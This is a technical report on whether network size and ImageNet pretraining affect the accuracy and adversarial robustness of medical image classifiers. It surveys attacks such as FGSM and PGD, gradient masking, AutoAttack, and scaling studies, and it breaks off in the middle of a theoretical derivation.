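# Model size and adversarial robustness of pretrained networks in medical imaging

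## What adversarial robustness, network size and pretraining mean

A medical image classifier assigns a diagnosis to a scan or photograph of a patient. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers usually start with a large network already trained to classify ImageNet, a set of over a million everyday photographs, and continue its training on medical images. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still gives the right diagnosis when someone alters the image, too slightly to see, to change that diagnosis.

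Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that looks for this damage without a clinician's input. In the same month, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) reported an attack on a similar system. The team took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on photographs of the back of the eye (fundus photographs) to identify patients who need a specialist. It classified 91.0% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. The team then changed every photograph slightly, in a pattern calculated from the network itself, and accuracy fell to 0.00%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, and the team judged the changes invisible to a human observer. No pixel value changed by more than 0.02, which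 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file if intensity ran from 0 to 1 (the paper does not give the scale).

A hospital building such a classifier could fine-tune ResNet-50, which has about 24 million adjustable weights, or train a plain five-layer network with about a third as many. Small networks of that kind reach much the same accuracy on unaltered images. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, think larger networks are easier to fool, and they advise practitioners who lack the means to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately. For everyday photographs, though, larger networks are usually expected to be more robust.

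The answer could matter because some people could profit from fooling medical imaging systems. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who alters borderline images so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery, and an insurer who alters mildly positive retinal images to pay for fewer operations. They also note that nearly all the successful medical systems of the time were built from the same few ImageNet networks, which could help an attacker fool a system they have never seen.

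*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) gave another early demonstration that April, on photographs of skin lesions and on brain MRI. As a control, Paschali and colleagues added random noise to the skin photographs, matched to the attacks on a standard measure of how similar two images look. The noise lowered the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, from 71.0% to 69.3%. The attacks lowered it to 64.1% on average, even though they were computed on separately trained networks. Adversarial perturbations therefore differ from poor image quality, and good results on noisy images are weak evidence of robustness.

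### How the attacks work

Write x for the image, a long list of pixel intensities, and y for its true label. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. During training, an optimiser changes the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to push the loss up:

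find the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε (epsilon) is the most that any one pixel may change. The set of images within that limit is called the L∞ ball of radius ε around x, because the L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Even a small ε can allow a large total change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has 150,528 intensity values, and an attack can change all of them by ε at once, each in whichever direction raises the loss.

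This report gives ε in units of 1/255 of the intensity range, so 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Published figures need some care because the image scale can differ. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) rescales its images to run from −1 to 1, a range two units wide, so a change of 1/255 on that scale would be only half a brightness step.

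The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives a rough solution in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. Pixels with a positive entry go up by ε, and pixels with a negative entry go down by ε. If the loss were a straight-line function of the image, no attack inside the ball could do better. Real networks bend, though, and a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

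xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π puts any pixel that has left its permitted range back at the nearest permitted value. (The attack climbs the loss in spite of its name.)

If a pixel's original brightness is 120 out of 255 and ε is 2/255, the pixel may lie anywhere from 118 to 122. PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball, say 121.3 for this pixel. With α set to 1/255, each step changes the brightness by 1. If the gradient entry for the pixel is +0.004, its sign is +1, so the pixel moves up to 122.3, which is out of bounds, and the projection returns it to 122. Every other pixel has moved too, so the gradient entry for this one may have changed. If it is now −0.00001, its sign is −1 and the pixel moves down to 121, a step of the same size even though the gradient is much smaller. Only a gradient of exactly zero produces no step, which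 matters for one of the ways evaluations go wrong.

Both formulas use the gradient of the network under attack, so the attacker needs its weights. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can mount a transfer attack by training a substitute network, called a surrogate, computing the perturbation on the surrogate and sending the altered image to the real target. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with a surrogate of the same architecture, and accuracy fell to 0.01% on fundus photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images, compared with 0.00% on all three tasks with full access. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) regard transfer as the most realistic threat to medical systems, since outsiders rarely have the weights. White-box results are easier to interpret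 when comparing network sizes because they depend only on the target. Transfer results also depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, which can differ between two equally robust networks.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the network must give one particular wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but a targeted attack is harder when there are four, as in the retinal scans that Rodriguez and colleagues used. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, so their figures for those scans may overstate how well the networks would resist an untargeted attack.

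### Four meanings of size

Researchers measure network size in at least four ways. The parameter count is the number of trainable weights, and "size" in this report means parameter count unless otherwise stated. Depth is the number of layers an image passes through in sequence. Width is the number of channels, or separate feature maps, that each layer produces. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the network needs to process one image.

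CBR-LargeT shows how much these can differ. It belongs to a family of plain networks designed for medical images, and CBR stands for the operations in each block, which are convolution, batch normalisation (which rescales the values by their average and spread) and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). Rodriguez and colleagues describe the network as having five convolutional layers with 7 × 7 filters. The first layer has 32 filters, and the number doubles with each later layer. Every filter covers all of its layer's input channels, so a layer has 7 × 7 × (channels in) × (filters) weights. The last two columns below assume a colour image, convolutions that move one pixel at a time with padded edges, and pooling that halves the height and width after each layer.

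| Layer | Channels in | Filters | Weights | Output positions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 32 | 4,704 | 224 × 224 | 0.24 billion |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 100,352 | 112 × 112 | 1.26 billion |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 401,408 | 56 × 56 | 1.26 billion |
| 4 | 128 | 256 | 1,605,632 | 28 × 28 | 1.26 billion |
| 5 | 256 | 512 | 6,422,528 | 14 × 14 | 1.26 billion |
| Total | | | 8,534,624 | | about 5.3 billion |

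Batch normalisation and the final classification layer add few weights, so CBR-LargeT has about 8.5 million, three quarters of them in its last convolution. ResNet-50 has close to three times as many weights and ten times the depth. Yet it needs only about 4 billion multiplications for the same image, so CBR-LargeT is the larger network when size is measured by compute. A deeper network can also have fewer weights. The standard 20-layer residual network for 32 × 32-pixel images has about 0.27 million, a thirtieth as many as the five-layer CBR-LargeT. A claim that smaller networks are more robust therefore needs a stated measure of size, because evidence for it under one measure may be evidence against it under another.

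An "overparameterised" network has many more weights than the task or the training set needs. The parameter count alone is not enough to determine this.

### Fine-tuning and adversarial training

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights learned on another task. Ma and colleagues use a typical procedure. They load ResNet-50 with its ImageNet weights and replace the top layer, which sorted photographs into ImageNet's categories, with a new layer of 128 units followed by one output per diagnosis. Then they train the network on medical images for 300 passes through the data, at a low learning rate so that the ImageNet weights change gradually. The new layer receives 2,048 numbers from the rest of the network, so it adds about 262,000 weights, roughly 1% of the total. Bortsova and colleagues attribute the popularity of fine-tuning to better performance after shorter training. The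 alternative is to set all the starting weights at random, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for every network they compared. A comparison between a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a small network trained from random weights changes both the size and the starting weights, so either could cause any difference in the results.

Adversarial training is the best-established defence. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

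minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

At each step of adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on the network, usually PGD with a few steps, and updates the weights on the attacked images. The attack is the inner maximisation, and ordinary training is the outer minimisation. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in standard training. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. However, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that a network with separate batch normalisation for real and attacked images showed no significant loss in AUC on large sets of chest X-rays. AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. On everyday photographs, larger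 networks have tended to benefit more from adversarial training, so a ranking of sizes under standard training may not hold for adversarially trained networks.

### What distorts a comparison of sizes

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated ε. It is limited by clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without an attack, so networks with different clean accuracy are hard to compare. For example, Paschali and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on half of a set of 1,300 skin-lesion photographs. Under attack, Inception-v3 lost about 7 points, Inception-v4 about 18, and the compact MobileNet about 24, and they concluded that depth seems to help. But Inception-v3 started at 71.0%, while the other two started at 81.0% and 80.0%. After the attacks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 had nearly the same accuracy,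 at 64.1% and 63.3%. Inception-v4 and MobileNet are a fairer comparison because they started one point apart. The larger Inception-v4 finished 7 points ahead, though the two differ in architecture as well as size. An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing networks with equal clean accuracy, or by attacking only the images that every network classifies correctly.

The choice of ε can affect how large the difference in robustness between two networks appears. An undefended network's robust accuracy starts at its clean accuracy and falls to near zero as ε grows, so any two such networks look alike at both ends of the curve but may differ widely in between. Rodriguez and colleagues tabulate each dataset at the ε where the most and least robust networks differ most, and that ε is twenty times larger for their retinal scans than for their skin photographs. This choice is legitimate as long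 as readers also see the whole curve, which Rodriguez and colleagues plot for ε from 0.01 to 10. Without the curve, readers can learn little from a table at one ε about which network is better in general.

Attacks also need enough steps of the right length. Forty steps of ε/40, one of Ma and colleagues' settings, can just move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball, while twenty steps of ε/10 can move it from one edge to the other. Beyond that, the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, often well below what a better schedule achieves. A comparison of network sizes can mislead if the same attack setting works well against one network but fails against the other.

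Robust accuracy varies more by chance than clean accuracy does. Rodriguez and colleagues trained every network ten times on ten random splits of the data. On skin photographs at one small ε, ResNet-50 averaged 43.6% accuracy under PGD with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, while its clean accuracy varied by less than one point. If two networks each vary that much, a 20-point difference between single runs could easily arise by chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 7 points, which is still too large to distinguish networks with similar robust accuracy.

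### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the hardest distortion to spot. It occurs when a network's gradients are too small or misleading for the attack to use, so the network passes the test even though it is still easy to fool.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen by accident. A network's raw class scores are its logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Suppose a fundus photograph gets a logit of 3 for retinopathy, which is correct, and 1 for healthy. The wrong class then has probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. For two classes the gradient of the cross-entropy works out as

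∇ₓL = p(wrong) · (∇ₓz(wrong) − ∇ₓz(true))

where z stands for a logit. With p(wrong) at 0.12 the attack has plenty to work with. Now multiply every logit by 100. The scores become 300 and 100, the larger is still the larger, and the network makes the same decision on this image and on every other. But p(wrong) is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probability to zero and the whole gradient with it. The sign of zero is zero, no pixel moves, and PGD reports perfect robustness for a network that is exactly as fragile as before.

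Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested a 110-layer residual network for small photographs whose designers had proposed a new loss function as a defence. At ε = 8/255, standard PGD left it with 90.2% robust accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided its logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size left 2.5%. Their own attack, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, left 0.3%. Standard PGD can also overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), it differed from stronger attacks by more than 7 points on 4 of 19 models, all of which had irregular logits or gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) counters this problem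 in one such defence by rescaling the logits by a constant while computing the attack, which does not change the network's decisions.

Logits can grow during ordinary training, without anyone scaling them deliberately. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging its logits, and a network with spare weights may enlarge them further than a small one. Networks of different sizes could therefore have different logit scales when tested, and PGD would be more effective against some than others. Masking can make a fragile network look robust, but it cannot account for a finding of fragility, because a successful attack demonstrates a real failure.

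### Checks on an evaluation

Croce and Hein's 2020 answer to these problems was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two of them are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, check their progress at intervals, and halve the step and return to the best point so far whenever fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein built to be immune to rescaling, the difference-of-logits ratio:

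DLR = −(z(true) − largest other z) / (largest z − third-largest z)

Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies the numerator and denominator by 100, so the ratio does not change. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified image. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes within the ball and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published models with defences. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8.

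An attack that does not use gradients is normally weaker than one that does. On a well-known adversarially trained model, accuracy was 53.1% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 44.8% under cross-entropy PGD, which does. For another defence the order was reversed, with 20.4% under Square Attack and 40.0% under PGD, which strongly suggests that the gradients were misleading.

AutoAttack can't be used unchanged on every medical task, because many tasks in this literature have only two classes, such as retinopathy or no retinopathy and melanoma or no melanoma. Its loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits needs at least three of them, and the version in the standard set, which targets up to nine wrong classes in turn, needs at least four. An evaluator can use the difference between the two logits instead, since multiplying both by 100 doesn't change the sign of any gradient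 entry. Without a substitute, cross-entropy, which masking defeats, would be the only loss left in the PGD part.

An evaluator can also estimate each image's minimum perturbation, the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, instead of fixing ε. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε, so one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. FAB estimates the minimum perturbation by treating the boundary between two classes as locally flat. For L∞, the distance to a flat boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute entries of that gap's gradient. If the gap is 2 and the sum is 400, the boundary is 0.005 away on an intensity scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. Scaling the logits multiplies the gap and the sum by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.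 FAB then steps towards the boundary, recomputes, and works back towards the original image. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable for large networks, so the result is always an upper bound, as is any robust accuracy measured with an attack, and a better attack may lower either one.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. They tested it on everyday photographs and handwritten digits, not on medical images. For medical systems, Bortsova and colleagues recommend simulating several attack scenarios, with surrogates that differ from the target in architecture and training data, because a surrogate that shares both can exaggerate the danger from an outside attacker.

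## Accuracy of small and large networks on unaltered medical images

Rodriguez and colleagues' advice to choose the smallest adequate model is useful only if small networks diagnose about as well as large ones. The main evidence that they do comes from a 2019 study of networks with 1 to 24 million parameters. Later studies have found gains from larger networks, but in most of these studies the smallest network had about 24 million parameters.

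### The CBR networks and ResNet-50

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) designed the CBR family to find out whether medical tasks need networks as large as those built for ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and standard networks keep most of their weights in the upper layers that distinguish these categories. The two medical tasks had only five outputs each. The team trained four CBR networks, as well as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, running each three times from random weights and three times from ImageNet weights.

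One task was to detect diabetic retinopathy that needs a specialist, using about 250,000 fundus photographs for training and 70,000 for testing. AUC figures here are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | AUC, random start | AUC, pretrained start | ImageNet top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6 | 96.7 | 93.9% |
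| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2 | 96.2 | 77.5% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8 | 95.8 | 75.1% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7 | 95.8 | 67.6% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8 | 95.8 | 73.5% |

Raghu and colleagues call these results comparable, which is reasonable given the 18-point gap between ResNet-50 and CBR-Tiny on ImageNet, but the small networks are still slightly worse. With pretrained weights, ResNet-50 ranks a patient who needs no specialist above one who does in 3.3% of pairs, CBR-LargeT in 3.8% and CBR-Tiny in 4.2%. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.05 points for these three networks, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences.

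Parameter count doesn't explain the order within the CBR family. CBR-LargeW has eight times as many parameters as CBR-Tiny and the same AUC. Both have four convolutional layers. CBR-LargeT has about as many parameters as CBR-LargeW but five layers, and it scores 0.4 points higher. Depth may be the reason, though the family has only one five-layer member. (The paper's appendix gives CBR-Tiny layers of 64 to 512 filters, which would need about 4.3 million weights. The published count fits layers of 32 to 256.)

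The other task used CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays with about 223,000 training images and five conditions to detect. When trained from random weights, CBR-LargeT beat ResNet-50 by 2.0 AUC points on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 2.6 on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and came within half a point on the other three conditions. CBR-Tiny trailed ResNet-50 by more than 3 points on both oedema and pleural effusion. The average AUC over the five conditions was 83.5 for ResNet-50, 84.2 for CBR-LargeT and 82.3 for CBR-Tiny. Results for a single condition varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points, so most of these differences are uncertain.

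Pretraining made little difference on the fundus photographs. On the X-rays, it raised the average for all four CBR networks, including by 0.1 points for CBR-LargeT and 1.2 points for CBR-Tiny, but lowered it by 0.2 points for ResNet-50.

### Smaller training sets

Many hospitals have only a few thousand labelled images. When Raghu and colleagues trained on 5,000 fundus photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2 to 94.6 but CBR-LargeT only from 93.6 to 93.9. The smaller CBR-LargeT therefore scored 1.4 points higher than ResNet-50 when both started from random weights, but 0.7 points lower when both were pretrained. The gain from pretraining ResNet-50 shrank as the training set grew, to 1.5 points at 10,000 images, 0.4 at 50,000 and 0.1 at 100,000.

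Much of that benefit may come from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than the visual features learned on ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained weights, which preserves their scale but none of the features. With 10,000 photographs, the AUC was 94.4, compared with 93.3 from a standard random start and 94.8 from the ImageNet weights, so scale alone recovered about three quarters of the gain.

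### Evidence of overparameterisation

ResNet-50 may be overparameterised if a network a third its size does nearly as well. Raghu and colleagues looked for further evidence by using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how much each layer changes during training.

Neurons in two networks have no natural pairing, since two neurons in one may share a job that a single neuron does in the other. CCA avoids the problem by comparing whole layers. The researcher feeds the same images to both networks and records the outputs of every neuron. This gives a matrix X for one layer and Y for the other, with a row for each image (or, in a convolutional layer, each position in each image) and a column for each neuron. CCA then finds the weighted sums of the columns that correlate most strongly:

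ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score summarises these correlations, for example by averaging them. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, with outputs u and v, and the other layer has neurons with outputs u + v and u − v. The correlation between any neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other is about 0.71 or −0.71, but the CCA score is 1 because each layer's outputs are linear combinations of the other's.

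The same method can compare a layer with itself before and after training. ResNet-50's lowest layer changed much less than the lowest layers of the smaller networks. This was true even when training started from random weights, so the quality of the ImageNet features can't fully explain it. In CBR-Small, which changed far more, training even erased some of the stripe-detecting filters from ImageNet pretraining. Raghu and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 is overparameterised for these tasks, so it can learn the diagnosis in its upper layers while its lower layers barely change.

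The evidence is indirect, because ResNet-50 is also much deeper. Each layer may need to change less because there are fifty of them, whatever the parameter count. Removing layers is a more direct test. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) cut the last block from a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and fine-tuned the rest on CheXpert. The shortened network was 4.2 times smaller, with no significant loss of AUC. Cutting a second block lowered the AUC by 3.7%, so the network had only limited spare capacity.

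Raghu and colleagues' results suggest that large networks have weights these tasks don't need. Their study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether those weights make a network easier to fool. Rodriguez and colleagues later examined this question with CBR-LargeT and other networks.

### Later evidence for larger networks

Ke and colleagues also compared 16 ImageNet networks on CheXpert, with and without pretraining. They reproduced the earlier finding that pretraining does little for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, but it helped 12 of the 16 networks. The average gain across all 16 was about 1.5 points of AUC. Smaller networks tended to gain the most. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million parameters, gained 4.0 points, while Inception-v4, with 42.7 million, lost 0.2.

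This seems to contradict the result with 5,000 photographs, where the large network gained most. However, one training set is more than 40 times the size of the other, and the small networks differ in design. MobileNetV2 is a deep, compact network built for ImageNet, whereas CBR-LargeT has five plain layers. Ke and colleagues also trained for only three passes through the data, which may favour pretrained networks because they learn faster at first.

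Without pretraining, the larger of the 16 networks tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between size and score (1 would mean that the larger network always scored higher). Pretraining lowered the correlation to 0.56 and left all 16 within 1.3 points of each other. MobileNetV2 reached 85.4, and ResNet-101, which is twenty times its size, reached 86.3. EfficientNet-B2, with 7.7 million parameters, scored highest at 86.6. Size also made little difference within a family of networks, so architecture seems to matter more than size on this task.

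A stronger case for size comes from Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned networks of 24 to 380 million parameters to diagnose skin conditions, read chest X-rays and predict breast cancer from mammograms. They also varied the number of photographs used in pretraining, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

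| Parameters | Pretraining images | Skin conditions, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC | Mammograms, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 1.3 million | 59.3% | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| 24 million | 300 million | 61.9% | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| 380 million | 1.3 million | 62.0% | 76.9 | 86.8 |
| 380 million | 300 million | 64.0% | 77.4 | 87.1 |

With ordinary ImageNet pretraining, the sixteen-fold increase in size added 2.7 points on skin conditions, 0.4 on X-rays and 0.2 on mammograms. Skin conditions had the smallest training set, about 13,000 cases, compared with about 61,000 for mammograms and 167,000 for X-rays. This may not be the reason for the larger gain, because skin photographs also look the most like ImageNet, and the skin task was scored by accuracy over 27 categories rather than AUC.

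The differences grew when Mustafa and colleagues tested the networks on patients from elsewhere. On chest X-rays from another hospital, the largest network with the most pretraining scored 76.9, and the smallest network with the least pretraining scored 72.8. Part of that gap is specific to this small network, since an ordinary ResNet-50 of the same size, with batch normalisation, scored 75.0.

These results also weaken the argument that layers which barely change during training are spare capacity. The larger networks' weights changed less during fine-tuning, yet these networks were still more accurate. Weights that hardly change can evidently be useful when they start from good pretrained features. That explanation doesn't cover the ResNet-50 that Raghu and colleagues trained from random weights, so these results don't refute their evidence of spare capacity.

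The smallest network in this comparison is as large as the largest one in *Transfusion*, so the two findings are compatible. A network of 8 million parameters can nearly match one of 24 million, and one of 380 million can beat both.

### Foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons include foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data so that they can be reused for many tasks. According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, developers expect larger models to perform better because performance has generally improved as models, datasets and computing power grew together.

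*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) tested that expectation on four eye-imaging tasks. RETFound, a foundation model with 303 million parameters, was pretrained on retinal images. SwinV2-tiny, a vision transformer with 27.6 million parameters, was pretrained on ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to compare. The table gives the accuracy of SwinV2-tiny and of the best RETFound version for each task.

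| Task | Images in dataset | SwinV2-tiny | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular oedema, 3 classes | 2,264 | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT), 8 classes | 24,000 | 97.93% | 97.29% |
| Glaucoma, 3 classes | 114,381 | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Retinopathy severity, 5 grades | 143,669 | 69.61% | 71.15% |

RETFound was clearly ahead only on retinopathy severity, where the grades differ subtly and some are rare. It also had the higher AUC on glaucoma, 98.3 compared with 98.1, so which network did better there depends on the measure. Isztl and colleagues used a fixed random seed and reported each network's best validation accuracy during training, so differences of less than a point may not hold for new patients.

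Pretraining made far more difference here than in *Transfusion*. It raised SwinV2-tiny from 55.6% to 69.6% on retinopathy severity, and a larger vision transformer from 41.8% to 65.8%. On macular oedema, it added 20.3 points for SwinV2-tiny but only 4.2 for ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a convolutional network. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, whereas standard vision transformers must learn much of this from data. The finding in *Transfusion* that pretraining adds little therefore shouldn't be extended to transformers.

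*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared starting weights on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. DINOv3 is a family of models that Meta trained on unlabelled everyday photographs. Its largest member, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than networks of 86 to 89 million, but the comparison favours the smaller networks because the team fine-tuned all their weights and kept the large model's frozen. With a convolutional network and images of 512 × 512 pixels, starting from DINOv3 weights gave the best results on all six adult datasets. On the one children's dataset, with 9,125 images, neither DINOv3 nor higher resolution nor the choice of network made a significant difference.

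Other studies have also found that larger models are not reliably better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested three sizes of frozen DINOv3 model on a range of scans and found no consistent improvement with size. In *Adapting Foundation Models for Annotation-Efficient Adnexal Mass Segmentation in Cine Images* (2026), models outlined masses near the ovary. Overlap with the correct outline rose from 0.941 to 0.945 as the model grew from about 65 to 130 million parameters, then fell at 349 million. Size may help more when the whole model is fine-tuned. In *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025), larger versions did better on large sets of skin photographs and chest X-rays.

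### Where small networks still keep up

The evidence for using a network of 1 to 8 million parameters is strongest for detecting referable retinopathy and common chest conditions with about 200,000 training images. A hospital with 5,000 fundus photographs could also use CBR-LargeT and score less than a point of AUC below a pretrained ResNet-50. The evidence is weaker for tasks with many similar categories, such as skin conditions or grades of retinopathy, and for patients from other hospitals, where larger models have had clearer gains. Isztl and colleagues' smallest network had 22.8 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50, so we can't tell from their "compact" models whether a CBR network would perform as well as a foundation model.

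## How the number of parameters could affect robustness in theory

A small network and a large one that diagnose about equally well might still differ in how easy they are to fool. Theorists have proved some results that favour large networks and others that favour small ones, mostly by starting from different assumptions.

### A linear classifier

Consider a classifier for two diagnoses that multiplies every pixel intensity by a weight and adds up the results:

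z(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Here d is the number of intensity values, and a positive z means disease. Because z is a straight-line function of the image, a single FGSM step is the best possible attack. It moves every pixel by ε, so the largest possible shift in z is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values add up to about 1,505, and at ε = 1/255 the attacker can shift z by about 5.9, enough to change the diagnosis of a diseased image with z = 4. Each intensity value contributes only about 0.00004 to the shift on average, but the contributions all have the same sign. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, z typically shifts by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

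The formula depends directly on the input dimension and the size of the weights, and the parameter count matters only through them. For example, inserting a layer of 100 units without ReLU between the pixels and the output would raise the number of weights from about 150,000 to 15 million. The network would still compute a weighted sum of the pixels. It could be the same sum as before, in which case the largest shift would still be 5.9.

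### Margin and Lipschitz constant

The same reasoning extends to deep networks if we replace z with the margin and the sum of the weights with a Lipschitz constant. The margin of an image is the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. The local Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the fastest rate at which the margin can change within the attacker's limit. For L∞ attacks, it is the largest sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient at any point within that limit. For the linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, so Lip is the 1,505 computed above.

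An attack has to bring the margin down to zero, and a change of ε can lower it by at most ε · Lip. The network's answer therefore can't change as long as

ε < margin / Lip

With a margin of 4 and a Lip of 1,505, the image is safe up to about 0.68/255. This limit is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network, the image is guaranteed to be safe up to this limit but may also withstand larger perturbations, because the gradient can be steeper elsewhere in the ball than along the attacker's best path. The FAB attack described earlier uses a similar ratio, but it takes the gradient at one point at a time, so its result is only an estimate.

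Both parts of the ratio matter. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small Lipschitz constant alone is no evidence of robustness, because rescaling the logits changes the constant. The paper also notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known exact method is practical for large networks in general. The question for theory is whether extra parameters tend to raise or lower the ratio.

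### The law of robustness

The main theoretical case for large networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that a network with too few parameters can't fit noisy training labels smoothly. Their theorem covers networks with p parameters, trained on n images of dimension d, under three main assumptions:

- The weights have limited size, and a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the output.
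- The labels are partly random, so that no function of the image can predict them perfectly. The average variance of this noise is σ².
- The images come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Isoperimetry is a precise version of the observation that, in high dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on nearly all inputs. For any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant Lip, and any t ≥ 0, it requires

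P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2c·Lip²))

where c is a constant that belongs to the distribution. Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere satisfy it when suitably scaled. Now suppose that a network's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by some amount η, which it can only achieve by memorising part of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

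Lip ≳ (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

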